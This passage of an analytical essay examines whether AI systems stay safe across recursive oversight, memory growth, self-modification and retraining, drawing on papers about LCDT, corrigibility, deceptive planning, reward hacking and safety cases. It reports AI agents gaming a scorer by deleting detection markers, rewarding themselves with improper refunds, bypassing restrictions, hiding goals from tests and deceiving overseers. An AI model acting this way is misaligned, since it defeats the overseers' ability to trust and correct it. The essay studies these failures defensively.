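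*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) models a single round of recursive oversight. The user combines the weaker systems' answers into an approximate answer and uses it as the training target for the stronger system. The target exists before the stronger system answers, so the stronger system cannot gain by influencing it and has no control incentive on it by the graphical test described earlier.

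The diagram leaves out how the weaker systems came about and what happens to the new system afterwards. Everitt and colleagues considered drawing the earlier systems as agents that make their own decisions, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. They said one can treat running those systems as an implementation detail. They also acknowledged that it can be tricky to model a system that starts out agent-like and becomes less goal-directed by modifying itself or breaking.

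The one-round diagram is reasonable for comparing training schemes, which was its purpose, but a safety claim about many rounds depends on what the diagram omits. If an assistant wrongly reports that few readers changed their opinions, the reviewer may build that mistake into the next assistant's target. The diagram doesn't show whether such errors shrink or grow from round to round.

Unrolling the diagram also adds a path from each assistant's answers to the next assistant's target. An assistant rewarded only for its own round has no incentive to use that path. But if the developers keep whichever assistants have the highest-scoring successors, they favour assistants that give easily imitated answers, such as "the recommender is fine". Krueger and colleagues' experiments on short-sighted learners showed that this kind of outer loop can change what a learner pursues.

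### Cutting the links to later decisions

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post from 2021, proposes an agent that would ignore such paths. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects according to its causal model. Under LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, the agent first edits that model by cutting the last link in every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then plans as if nothing it does now can change what anyone decides later.

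LCDT is meant to prevent deception without defining it. Nobody has a definition precise enough to forbid only deception, so the post proposes a broader restriction, under which the agent sees no benefit in changing what people decide. Deceiving people is useful mainly because it changes their decisions.

One of the post's test problems concerns imitation, illustrated here with invented numbers. An assistant has to match a reviewer's verdict in ten rounds and knows what the reviewer will say in the first nine. The first nine rounds are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 100. If the assistant gets all nine wrong, the reviewer copies its tenth answer. Otherwise the reviewer tosses a coin to decide the tenth verdict. An ordinary causal agent deliberately fails the first nine rounds to collect 100 points, because honest imitation would earn only 59 on average. An LCDT agent assumes that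 its early answers cannot affect the reviewer's last verdict, so it imitates honestly.

In another problem, the agent has a goal its developers would object to, and it cannot tell training from deployment. Defecting earns 1 point in training, where an overseer is watching, and 4 points in deployment. An ordinary agent has a reason to cooperate at least some of the time so that it reaches deployment. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so it always defects. The post presents this as the desired result, because developers would discover the bad goal during training.

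LCDT also removes a reason for self-modification. An ordinary agent that has to imitate the tree of humans might alter its internal model of the tree to make the simulated people easier to predict. An LCDT agent ignores any causal link from its decision to those people, so it sees nothing to gain from the change.

LCDT severely limits what an agent can do, since the agent has no incentive even to ask someone to open a door. The post therefore suggests using LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems, especially the tree of humans, because a simulator doesn't have to influence anyone.

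#### Planning over several steps

Cutting the links to an agent's own later decisions also removes an ordinary way of planning. Suppose a recommender is planning a week of posts that explain an election. A normal planner can reason that choosing the introduction on Monday will lead it to choose the follow-up on Tuesday. An LCDT agent has cut the link between those two choices, so it can't plan this way.

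Some long plans are still possible under LCDT. The post's example is an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it already expects its later self to continue the work. The agent needs a fixed assumption about its own future behaviour, and the plan works only if the result doesn't depend on another agent. If the agent assumes that it will do nothing later, it has no reason to start anything that takes more than one step. If it assumes that it will keep acting much as it does now, it may pursue the kind of long-term plan that LCDT's supporters hoped to avoid. The post leaves open how to choose this assumption.

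The post describes a less drastic restriction, under which the agent takes into account its influence on the next decision but not on later ones. This does not solve the problem, because the agent modifies itself in most of the test problems that allow self-modification and deceives in the repeated imitation problem.

Holtman, whose work on counterfactual planning appeared earlier, commented on the post that LCDT is another case of planning with a deliberately inaccurate model. He agreed that it removes incentives to control other agents' decisions, but he did not think it removes every incentive to deceive. He was more doubtful about self-modification. The post's problems include only one decision about self-modification, and Holtman could not easily see how to extend them to an agent that makes several decisions over time, which usually takes many extra nodes to diagram. He therefore limited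 his own safety analysis to the manipulation of other agents. Iterated amplification has many rounds, so his doubt applies to the case where LCDT would be most useful.

LCDT also depends on labels that mark which parts of the model are agents. If the model represents a reader as a collection of habits and reactions, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT has no links to cut. Readers of the post also pointed out that an agent unable to change which button a reviewer presses might still rewire the buttons.

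Even a perfect LCDT assistant would make only its own round safer. The next round trains a new assistant, and LCDT does not guarantee that it will also be an LCDT agent. The post expresses the hope that a stronger version would let an overseer check each new system for this kind of decision-making. Such a check could supply the missing premise of the induction, but nobody had built one.

### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

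Christiano's own argument allows each version to be slightly wrong. In a passage quoted in Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Christiano argues that a corrigible agent, one disposed to accept correction, can know its overseer's preferences only roughly and still know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve. The agent will therefore help improve it, and will prefer to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Many imperfect starting points then lead to the same good outcome, as in the basins of attraction described earlier. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because they stay on course unless they jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

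This is a claim about dynamics, and a simple update rule shows what it needs. Let e be the share of situations in which an assistant would act against its overseer's wishes, and let e′ be the share for its successor. Suppose that correction removes half the error in each round and that training the successor adds 2 percentage points:

e′ = 0.5e + 0.02.

Starting from 10 per cent, the error falls to 7, 5.5 and 4.75 per cent, and eventually settles at 4 per cent. Starting from zero, it would rise to the same level. In the earlier calculation of pⁿ, safety was never restored once lost, whereas here correction keeps restoring part of it.

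The outcome depends heavily on how much each round corrects. The error settles at 20 per cent if each round removes only a tenth of it, and at 100 per cent if each round removes a fiftieth. These figures also assume that each round still adds only 2 points of new error as the systems become more capable. And the rule may hold only when the error is low. If an agent starts to resist correction once its error passes 30 per cent, a single design change that adds 30 points can put it beyond correction.

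Someone also has to decide whether 4 per cent is acceptable. It may be if those cases are just awkward answers, but not if they include rare ones in which the assistant helps a dangerous successor get past its tests.

A corrigible agent, unlike the realistic agent described earlier, does not protect its original goal from correction. Max Harms, who also defends the basin argument, proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect. According to the summary of an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers. So no one has yet measured how much error each round of correction would remove.

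### Errors that testing cannot find

Gillen accepts that developers could fix many problems by testing and correcting a roughly corrigible system. But he expects this process to "run out of fuel", meaning that developers will have fixed everything their tests can reveal while the most serious flaws remain.

He compares it to designing a cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, and the builders fix them. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builders need to understand how the ocean differs from the lake. The equivalent for AI is a system that has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers would have done most of their testing before any of that happened.

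Gillen gives examples from human psychology of flaws that could stay hidden until then. A person may have habits that satisfy parents and teachers, then examine those habits and drop the ones that no longer seem worth keeping. Or someone may seek the approval of an imagined mentor, then learn the mentor's blind spots well enough to do things the mentor would reject on reflection. An AI system with similar flaws could pass every test and still pursue unexpected goals later. He argues that machine learning makes this worse because developers can train a system out of bad behaviour without knowing whether they have removed the cause, and if the cause remains, they have lost the evidence of it.

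The update rule can express this. Suppose that each round adds 2 points of new error, and no test can detect half a point of it. Correction still halves the visible error, which settles at 3 per cent. The hidden error grows by half a point every round and reaches 10 per cent after 20 rounds. The total is then 13 per cent and rising, but the developers would see only a stable 3 per cent.

A corrigible system might point out its own flaws, but Gillen argues that for most of the important changes ahead, it would be guessing about its future self just as its developers are. A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which a system begins to notice a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen granted that this could happen, for instance if the system gradually realised that it knew more than its overseer, but he thought most cases would be more sudden. The commenter replied that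 people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with suspicions along the way, and Gillen conceded that this was a decent comparison.

Another commenter argued that a more capable system could do more of the correcting itself by studying what people want, so the capacity for correction would grow as the process continued. The commenter added that this works only if the people and the system together make progress on average, so that errors shrink. Gillen replied that such systems would correct the less important flaws. He worries about flaws that a system would see no reason to fix, however carefully it examined itself.

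Gillen concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. His argument supports the general problem better than it supports that estimate. He reached the estimate by imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging how likely they were, and he acknowledges that this method could overestimate the risk by encouraging people to invent implausible flaws. The argument does show that a falling error rate on tests is evidence of a basin only if the tests can also detect the errors that matter later.

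### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Nate Soares made a related argument in the 2023 essay "Deep Deceptiveness". He imagines an AI system working on a difficult scientific problem. Its developers have trained it to turn away from thoughts about deceiving them, although deceiving them would help it finish the task. The system has also learned general ways of getting past obstacles, such as restating a problem in different terms, solving it in that form and translating the solution back. These methods lead it to a plan that misleads its developers. Each step looks like ordinary problem-solving, so the training against deceptive thoughts never applies.

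The same thing could happen in a tree of assistants. Suppose one assistant identifies which readers are easily upset, another finds the posts that keep people reading longest, and a third schedules posts for the evening, when readers are tired. Each answer may be accurate and harmless on its own, but together they amount to a plan for agitating vulnerable readers. The first premise of the amplification argument, that combining safe answers gives a safe answer, would then be false.

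Checking the finished plan as well as the steps works when a reviewer can understand the plan, but developers want recursive oversight for cases in which reviewers can't. A system clever enough to find such a plan may also be able to recognise it as deceptive, but this helps only if the system has been trained to avoid all deception. If it has been trained only to avoid certain kinds of thought, it may recognise the deception and carry on. Soares's story is a thought experiment, so it shows how checks on single steps could fail, but not how often they would.

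### When AI systems assess their successors

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI systems do a growing share of safety research. Agent N helps people assess whether Agent N+1 is scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

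Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment even if none of the agents sabotages the research. Much of safety research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model shows about a more powerful one. Agents trained to win human approval on such tasks will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. This is a specific reason to expect the hidden part of the error to grow.

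Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. People currently choose most of the measures that research agents try to improve. If agents start proposing these measures themselves, a flaw in a measure will affect all later research that relies on it.

An assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research in it is correct. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and would fail together, they count as a single paper, and the probability falls only to 33 per cent. Papers by copies of one agent are especially likely to share such an assumption, because the copies have the same training and the same learned parameters.

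Bowkis and colleagues doubt that iterated amplification, in its present form, can produce reliable safety assessments. Some of the simpler questions that a hard question is split into will still need difficult judgements, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. They accept that splitting a question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is still unknown whether that is true of safety research.

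Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on later work to expose earlier mistakes, as most fields do, because an overconfident assessment may lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They add that if Agent N+1 will do safety research, showing that it is not scheming isn't enough. The assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2, because an agent that is safe to use may still produce research that they can't judge.

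Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the harder cases with tasks that experts can check but non-experts cannot. Researchers could then give non-experts different forms of AI help and compare their judgements with the experts' answers.

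## Do tests of a fixed version predict the running system?

People and earlier AI systems judge a new version mostly from tests of that version. These tests predict the running system's behaviour well if it continues to encounter situations like those in the tests and to respond to them in similar ways. Feedback can change the situations, the responses or both. Researchers have compared test results with later behaviour in several kinds of feedback loop, including some in which the system never changes.

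### Fixed networks in a moving aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five instructions: turn left or right, gently or sharply, or carry on. Its designers first stored the correct instruction for each situation in a very large table. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced the table and took up about a thousandth of the space.

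Those networks became a popular test case for researchers who verify neural networks. Most of this work checked how a network's output depends on its input. For example, one property is that the network outputs an instruction to turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers a single instruction. It doesn't cover how the aircraft moves in response or which instruction comes a second later, so it can't show that the aircraft avoids a collision.

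Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole loop. They started from every near-collision, with the two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards. At each step they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the instruction needed to reach the later ones. They stopped when no such position remained, or when the aircraft were so far apart (about 10 nautical miles) that the encounter was only beginning. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any collision they found on the original system without rounding.

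The assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that responded to commands immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn that took it back into that path.

Simulating many flights would have revealed only some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, each batch matching the size of an earlier evaluation of the networks. Batches averaged about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, so most of the converging batches had none. In all the near-collisions in the converging simulations, the unmanned aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second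 or less, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs never allows a near-collision, however long the encounter lasts, if the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't extend to the original networks, and it fails at 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

Anyone who had the networks and the equations of flight could have predicted the collisions, because nothing in the system changed. The earlier checks covered the networks but not the aircraft. This supports modeling the loop over time, at least where the physics is well understood, but a news publisher has no comparable equations for its readers' opinions.

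### A model that works for longer

A fixed language model can also behave differently when it runs for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

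OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

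This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no failure rates. The first tests, designed for shorter tasks, did not predict behaviour in long sessions well. But OpenAI found that the model behaved more safely in use when it did better on tests built from real incidents. Nobody could have written those tests in advance, because they came from watching the model run. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

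### A fixed model with a growing memory

Many language-model agents change even though the model's learned parameters stay the same. They store short accounts of finished tasks and add the relevant ones to the model's input when a new task arrives, so past outputs become part of later inputs.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured what this does to safety in seven models. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing simulated household chores. The experimenters then gave them harmful tasks and counted how many the agents carried out. These are the percentages for four of the models:

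| Model | Web tasks, no memory | Web tasks, with memory | Household tasks, no memory | Household tasks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |

For seven models and three sets of harmful tasks, the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

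Longer inputs can make models less reliable, so the experimenters also replaced the memories with extra general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the harmful web tasks, compared with 37 per cent without memory and 51 per cent with memories it had built up during use. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories rather than their length. Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of harmless tasks describe how to get things done and contain no examples of refusing. When they added memories of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

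Tests without memory predicted part of this. On the web tasks, the four models in the table stayed in the same order. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B started within a point of each other and ended almost eight points apart. A test with an empty memory would cover only one of the system's possible histories, even if one treats the model and its memory together as a single fixed policy, as in the earlier example of Q-learning.

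In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harm that results from an agent's changes to itself. One of their agents spent three rounds on programming tasks and summarised what it had learned in notes. Without the notes, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code and successfully complied with 0.6 per cent. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent and complied with 20.6 per cent, a change that the first version's results did not predict. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original rate.

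Memory can also change an agent suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, Shao and colleagues gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had then started to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent follows a shortcut that earned good feedback even when it works against the user or the business.

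No test of the first version could have predicted when this would happen, because it depended on what a customer asked for. But testers could have found the weakness by planting such a memory at the start. Shao and colleagues did something similar in 40 hand-written cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases with the planted memories, and no model took it without any memory. The experimenters wrote the memories to be tempting, so the 60 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

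### Changes to the model, its tools and its workflow

Self-training changes the model's parameters. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps, during which each model set itself programming problems and learned from solving them. They tested the models every ten steps and found that the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually, even when the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one self-trained model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Testing only the first version would have missed the decline, but a few tests early in the run would have shown that the share was falling.

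Such changes are also hard to undo selectively. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that nobody can precisely roll back a change to a model's parameters, and that training may produce behaviour that no individual update contains. A developer who has kept the old version can restore it, but then loses the useful lessons along with the harmful ones.

An agent's workflow is the sequence of steps in which it calls its model. Shao and colleagues let a program optimise a workflow for programming tasks over 20 iterations, starting from a single step that produced an answer. The model stayed the same. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful compliance rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The new workflow looked innocuous, as it made three separate attempts and then picked the best one. However, this often meant picking the most detailed attempt,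 which for a harmful request can be the most harmful.

Someone could have used the first version's score to predict a drop, but only if they also knew about this change. If the three attempts were independent and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8 per cent of the time. That is close to the observed 5.6 per cent, though partly by luck. The experimenters ran the model with little randomness, so three attempts at the same request would often be much alike, and other changes to the workflow probably contributed to the drop.

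As with the aircraft networks, a safe tool can be unsafe in use. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent might write a tool for it. The second was similar, but security mattered. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. The tool was flawed in 34.5 per cent of the second tasks, and the agent used a sound tool carelessly in another 31 per cent. A scan of each new tool could catch only the first kind of failure. Shao and colleagues propose a further check whenever an agent reuses a tool, but they did not test it.

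Comparing an agent before and after such changes can't always separate their effect from chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each changing agent with one that could not change. The agents worked as personal assistants in a simulated workspace with emails, calendars, and financial and health records. They first did ordinary tasks whose feedback rewarded, for example, efficiency or completeness. The experimenters then froze the changed agent and gave both agents the same safety tests. In one example, the changed agent had learned a rule that was useful in an earlier task and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need, while the unchanged agent kept it private.

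Das and colleagues found failures of this kind without any attacker in all three models they tested, whether the agent had changed its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The changed agents also completed more tasks in all but one comparison. However, the experimenters chose tests that the unchanged agent passed, then reworded them to look for failures in the changed one. The results therefore show that a successor can fail where the first version passes, but not how often this happens.

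### Eighty rounds of selection for coding skill

Most developers of self-improving agents measure whether their agents become more capable. The Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each iteration, it picks a version from the archive, has that version rewrite part of its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The language model inside the agent and the procedure for picking versions stay fixed.

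The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50 per cent. In a separate run with Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make all the edits, the gains tapered off quickly.

The first agent's score was almost useless for predicting these gains. On SWE-bench, it solved 19 per cent of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23 per cent with o3-mini. The best redesigned agent solved 59.5, 50 and 33 per cent with the same models, reversing the order. The scores of intermediate versions could also be misleading. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a version scored lower than its parent but had descendants that scored higher than all earlier versions.

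Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But their main experiments scored only coding and did not measure, for example, how often the first and last agents refused harmful requests. Coding scores alone would not have revealed the drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured in their programming agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In their survey, Pu and colleagues found that tests of improvement procedures that agents revise and reuse focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints still hold.

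A separate run of 150 iterations had a goal closer to safety. The language model sometimes made up results for tools it had never used, and the agents were supposed to stop this. One version earned a perfect score of 2 after only two changes to the original code, but it did so by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results, without fixing the problem. Another version did reduce the problem but scored 1.67, so a developer who looked only at scores would have kept the version that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see these functions.

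### Measures that stayed stable

Some measures have held steady over repeated cycles. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and answering truthfully when questions invite common misconceptions. An index measured how far each answer had moved from the first in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical pattern.

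| Tasks | Quality at first | Quality at the end | Average drift (limit 0.44) | Share of rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |

Drift rose, then levelled off within three to five cycles. The rules required, for example, that code be valid and that the model not invent facts. All 170 violations came from the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

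This is weaker evidence of stability than the table suggests. In each cycle, feedback on the last answer goes into a new prompt, but the model never changes. The experiment also stops work on a task once drift passes 0.44, which helps keep the average below that limit. Sahoo and colleagues assume that drift would be higher without their safeguards, but they ran no comparison. The index also does not measure harm. It can rise when the model corrects a wrong answer, and it may stay low when the model gives a harmful answer in familiar wording.

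Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of tasks that settled within the limit is 27.5 per cent in one passage and 91.5 per cent in another. One task accounts for 117 of the recorded drops in quality, although no task ran for more than 20 cycles. The stable results for programming and mathematics are still plausible, since an unchanged model that keeps checking one answer against clear rules should drift little. They provide little evidence about an agent that rewrites its memory or code.

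### From short runs to long ones

The runs with language models lasted from three rounds to more than 800 steps, and safety changed differently across them. It declined gradually under self-training. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, it dropped early and then levelled off. In the customer-service simulation, it stayed the same for 50 rounds and then collapsed. A developer who saw only the first part of a run would not know which pattern to expect. Even levelling off may be temporary, since safety kept declining when Zhao and colleagues extended their runs beyond 800 steps.

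A short run is especially weak evidence about rare events. Suppose each block of ten rounds in the customer-service simulation had the same independent chance of containing a damaging refund. After five blocks without one, a developer could be 95 per cent confident only that this chance was below about 45 per cent. If it were 45 per cent, the next five blocks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such refund.

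The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much testing an agent has had. Three rounds of note-taking cut one agent's refusal rate by 45 percentage points, while 20 cycles of revising answers to mathematical problems led to no violations of the rules. The events an agent encounters during those updates matter more. Testers can supply a dangerous event early, as Shao and colleagues did with their planted memories, but they have to think of the event first.

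The proof for fast aircraft is the only one of these results that covers runs of any length. Bak and Tran had a fixed set of instructions and exact equations for what each one does, so they could search for every route to a collision. Nobody has comparable equations for how a language model will respond to the notes it will later write.

Developers without such equations can still examine each change as it happens. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats safety as a property of the transitions between versions, and proposes recording every update and how the system selected it. A reviewer could then see whether choices that each looked reasonable were adding up to drift. In the customer-service simulation, such a record would have included the refund and its high rating before the test at round 60 revealed the collapse, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise the high rating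 as a warning sign.

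## What a safety claim about a process has to state

Engineers had to make safety arguments for systems with feedback long before anyone retrained a recommender system. They traditionally relied on fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and chains of events, which follow the consequences of a first failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that both tend to miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

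One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors in its legs had probably sent a brief signal as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, so nobody could have found the cause by looking for a broken part.

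### Leveson's control loop

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* proposes treating safety as a problem of control. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her accident model, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback through sensors. The controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, chooses its actions using its model of how the process works. An accident happens when the control loop fails to keep the process within its safety constraints.

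Such loops also decay. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report Leveson's observation that organisations grow complacent after a period without accidents, while the controllers' model of the process goes out of date, until some event sets off an accident. Leveson thinks it is a mistake to address only that event, and Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a procedure for checking every change to the system.

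Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. With the publisher as controller of the news recommender, they might go like this:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. The loss could be readers who become hostile to one another, and the hazard a day on which more than 30 per cent of posts are partisan.
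2. The analyst draws the control structure. The publisher can release a version, withdraw it or stop the retraining, and learns about the posts from a weekly report.
3. For each action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. The publisher might leave a bad version running, replace a good version with a worse one, act a week late, or restart the retraining before anyone has found the fault.
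4. The analyst looks for reasons why each unsafe action might happen. For instance, the weekly report may rely on last year's list of partisan topics, so the publisher sees no problem.

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to loss of control over AI. They examine each part of a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI. Some of the failures they list come from the AI, which might hide its goals during tests or reject a command by claiming that the person who sent it is an impostor. Others come from people. A company may know that it should switch a system off but depend on it too heavily to do so, or a government may relax a rule after a few lucky years. The list also covers AI systems that change through learning or updates, because a controller may not notice that its picture of them is wrong.

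They tried their table of causes on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats, and many rows applied. This shows that an analyst can use the table, but they did not compare it with other methods. They also considered only the period when a system is in use, and left systems that improve themselves or modify their own training for later work. For the recommender, their loop covers the days between retrainings. Sunday's retraining needs a separate loop, in which the publisher controls what training may change.

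### Training stories

In a 2021 essay, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes the algorithm they want the model to end up running and explains why that algorithm would be good to have. The training rationale explains why training should produce that algorithm rather than another. Hubinger wants the goal to describe how the model works inside, because very different algorithms can behave alike during training.

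The recommender's training goal could be a program that estimates a reader's existing interests and finds matching posts. The rationale could be that a frozen predictor supplies the reward, so changing readers wouldn't increase it. This removes one reason for the program to agitate readers, but it doesn't show that the program will learn individual interests. It might instead learn that angry headlines score well with almost everyone. To rule this out, the publisher would need further evidence, such as tests on readers who dislike angry headlines. The rationale also has to hold for every Sunday's retraining, not just a single training run.

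Outside assessors have begun to examine claims of this kind. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes a November 2026 agreement for six people from Apollo Research to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

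### Safety cases for training that continues

In aviation and nuclear power, developers set out such arguments in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A system that keeps changing may leave that context or stop matching the description in the argument. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) therefore proposes that developers link the claims in a safety case to measurements they keep taking after release, and revise the case when a measurement no longer supports a claim.

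OpenAI turned to safety cases in September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and another model bypassed its network restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

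The documentation has to cover how training shapes the model, how developers contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should search the training tasks for rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if that rate crosses a set threshold. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning. Developers should test the containment by having recent versions from frontier runs try to break out. This test suits a changing system particularly well, because the attacker becomes more capable along with the model being contained.

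*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's approval process for training runs. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

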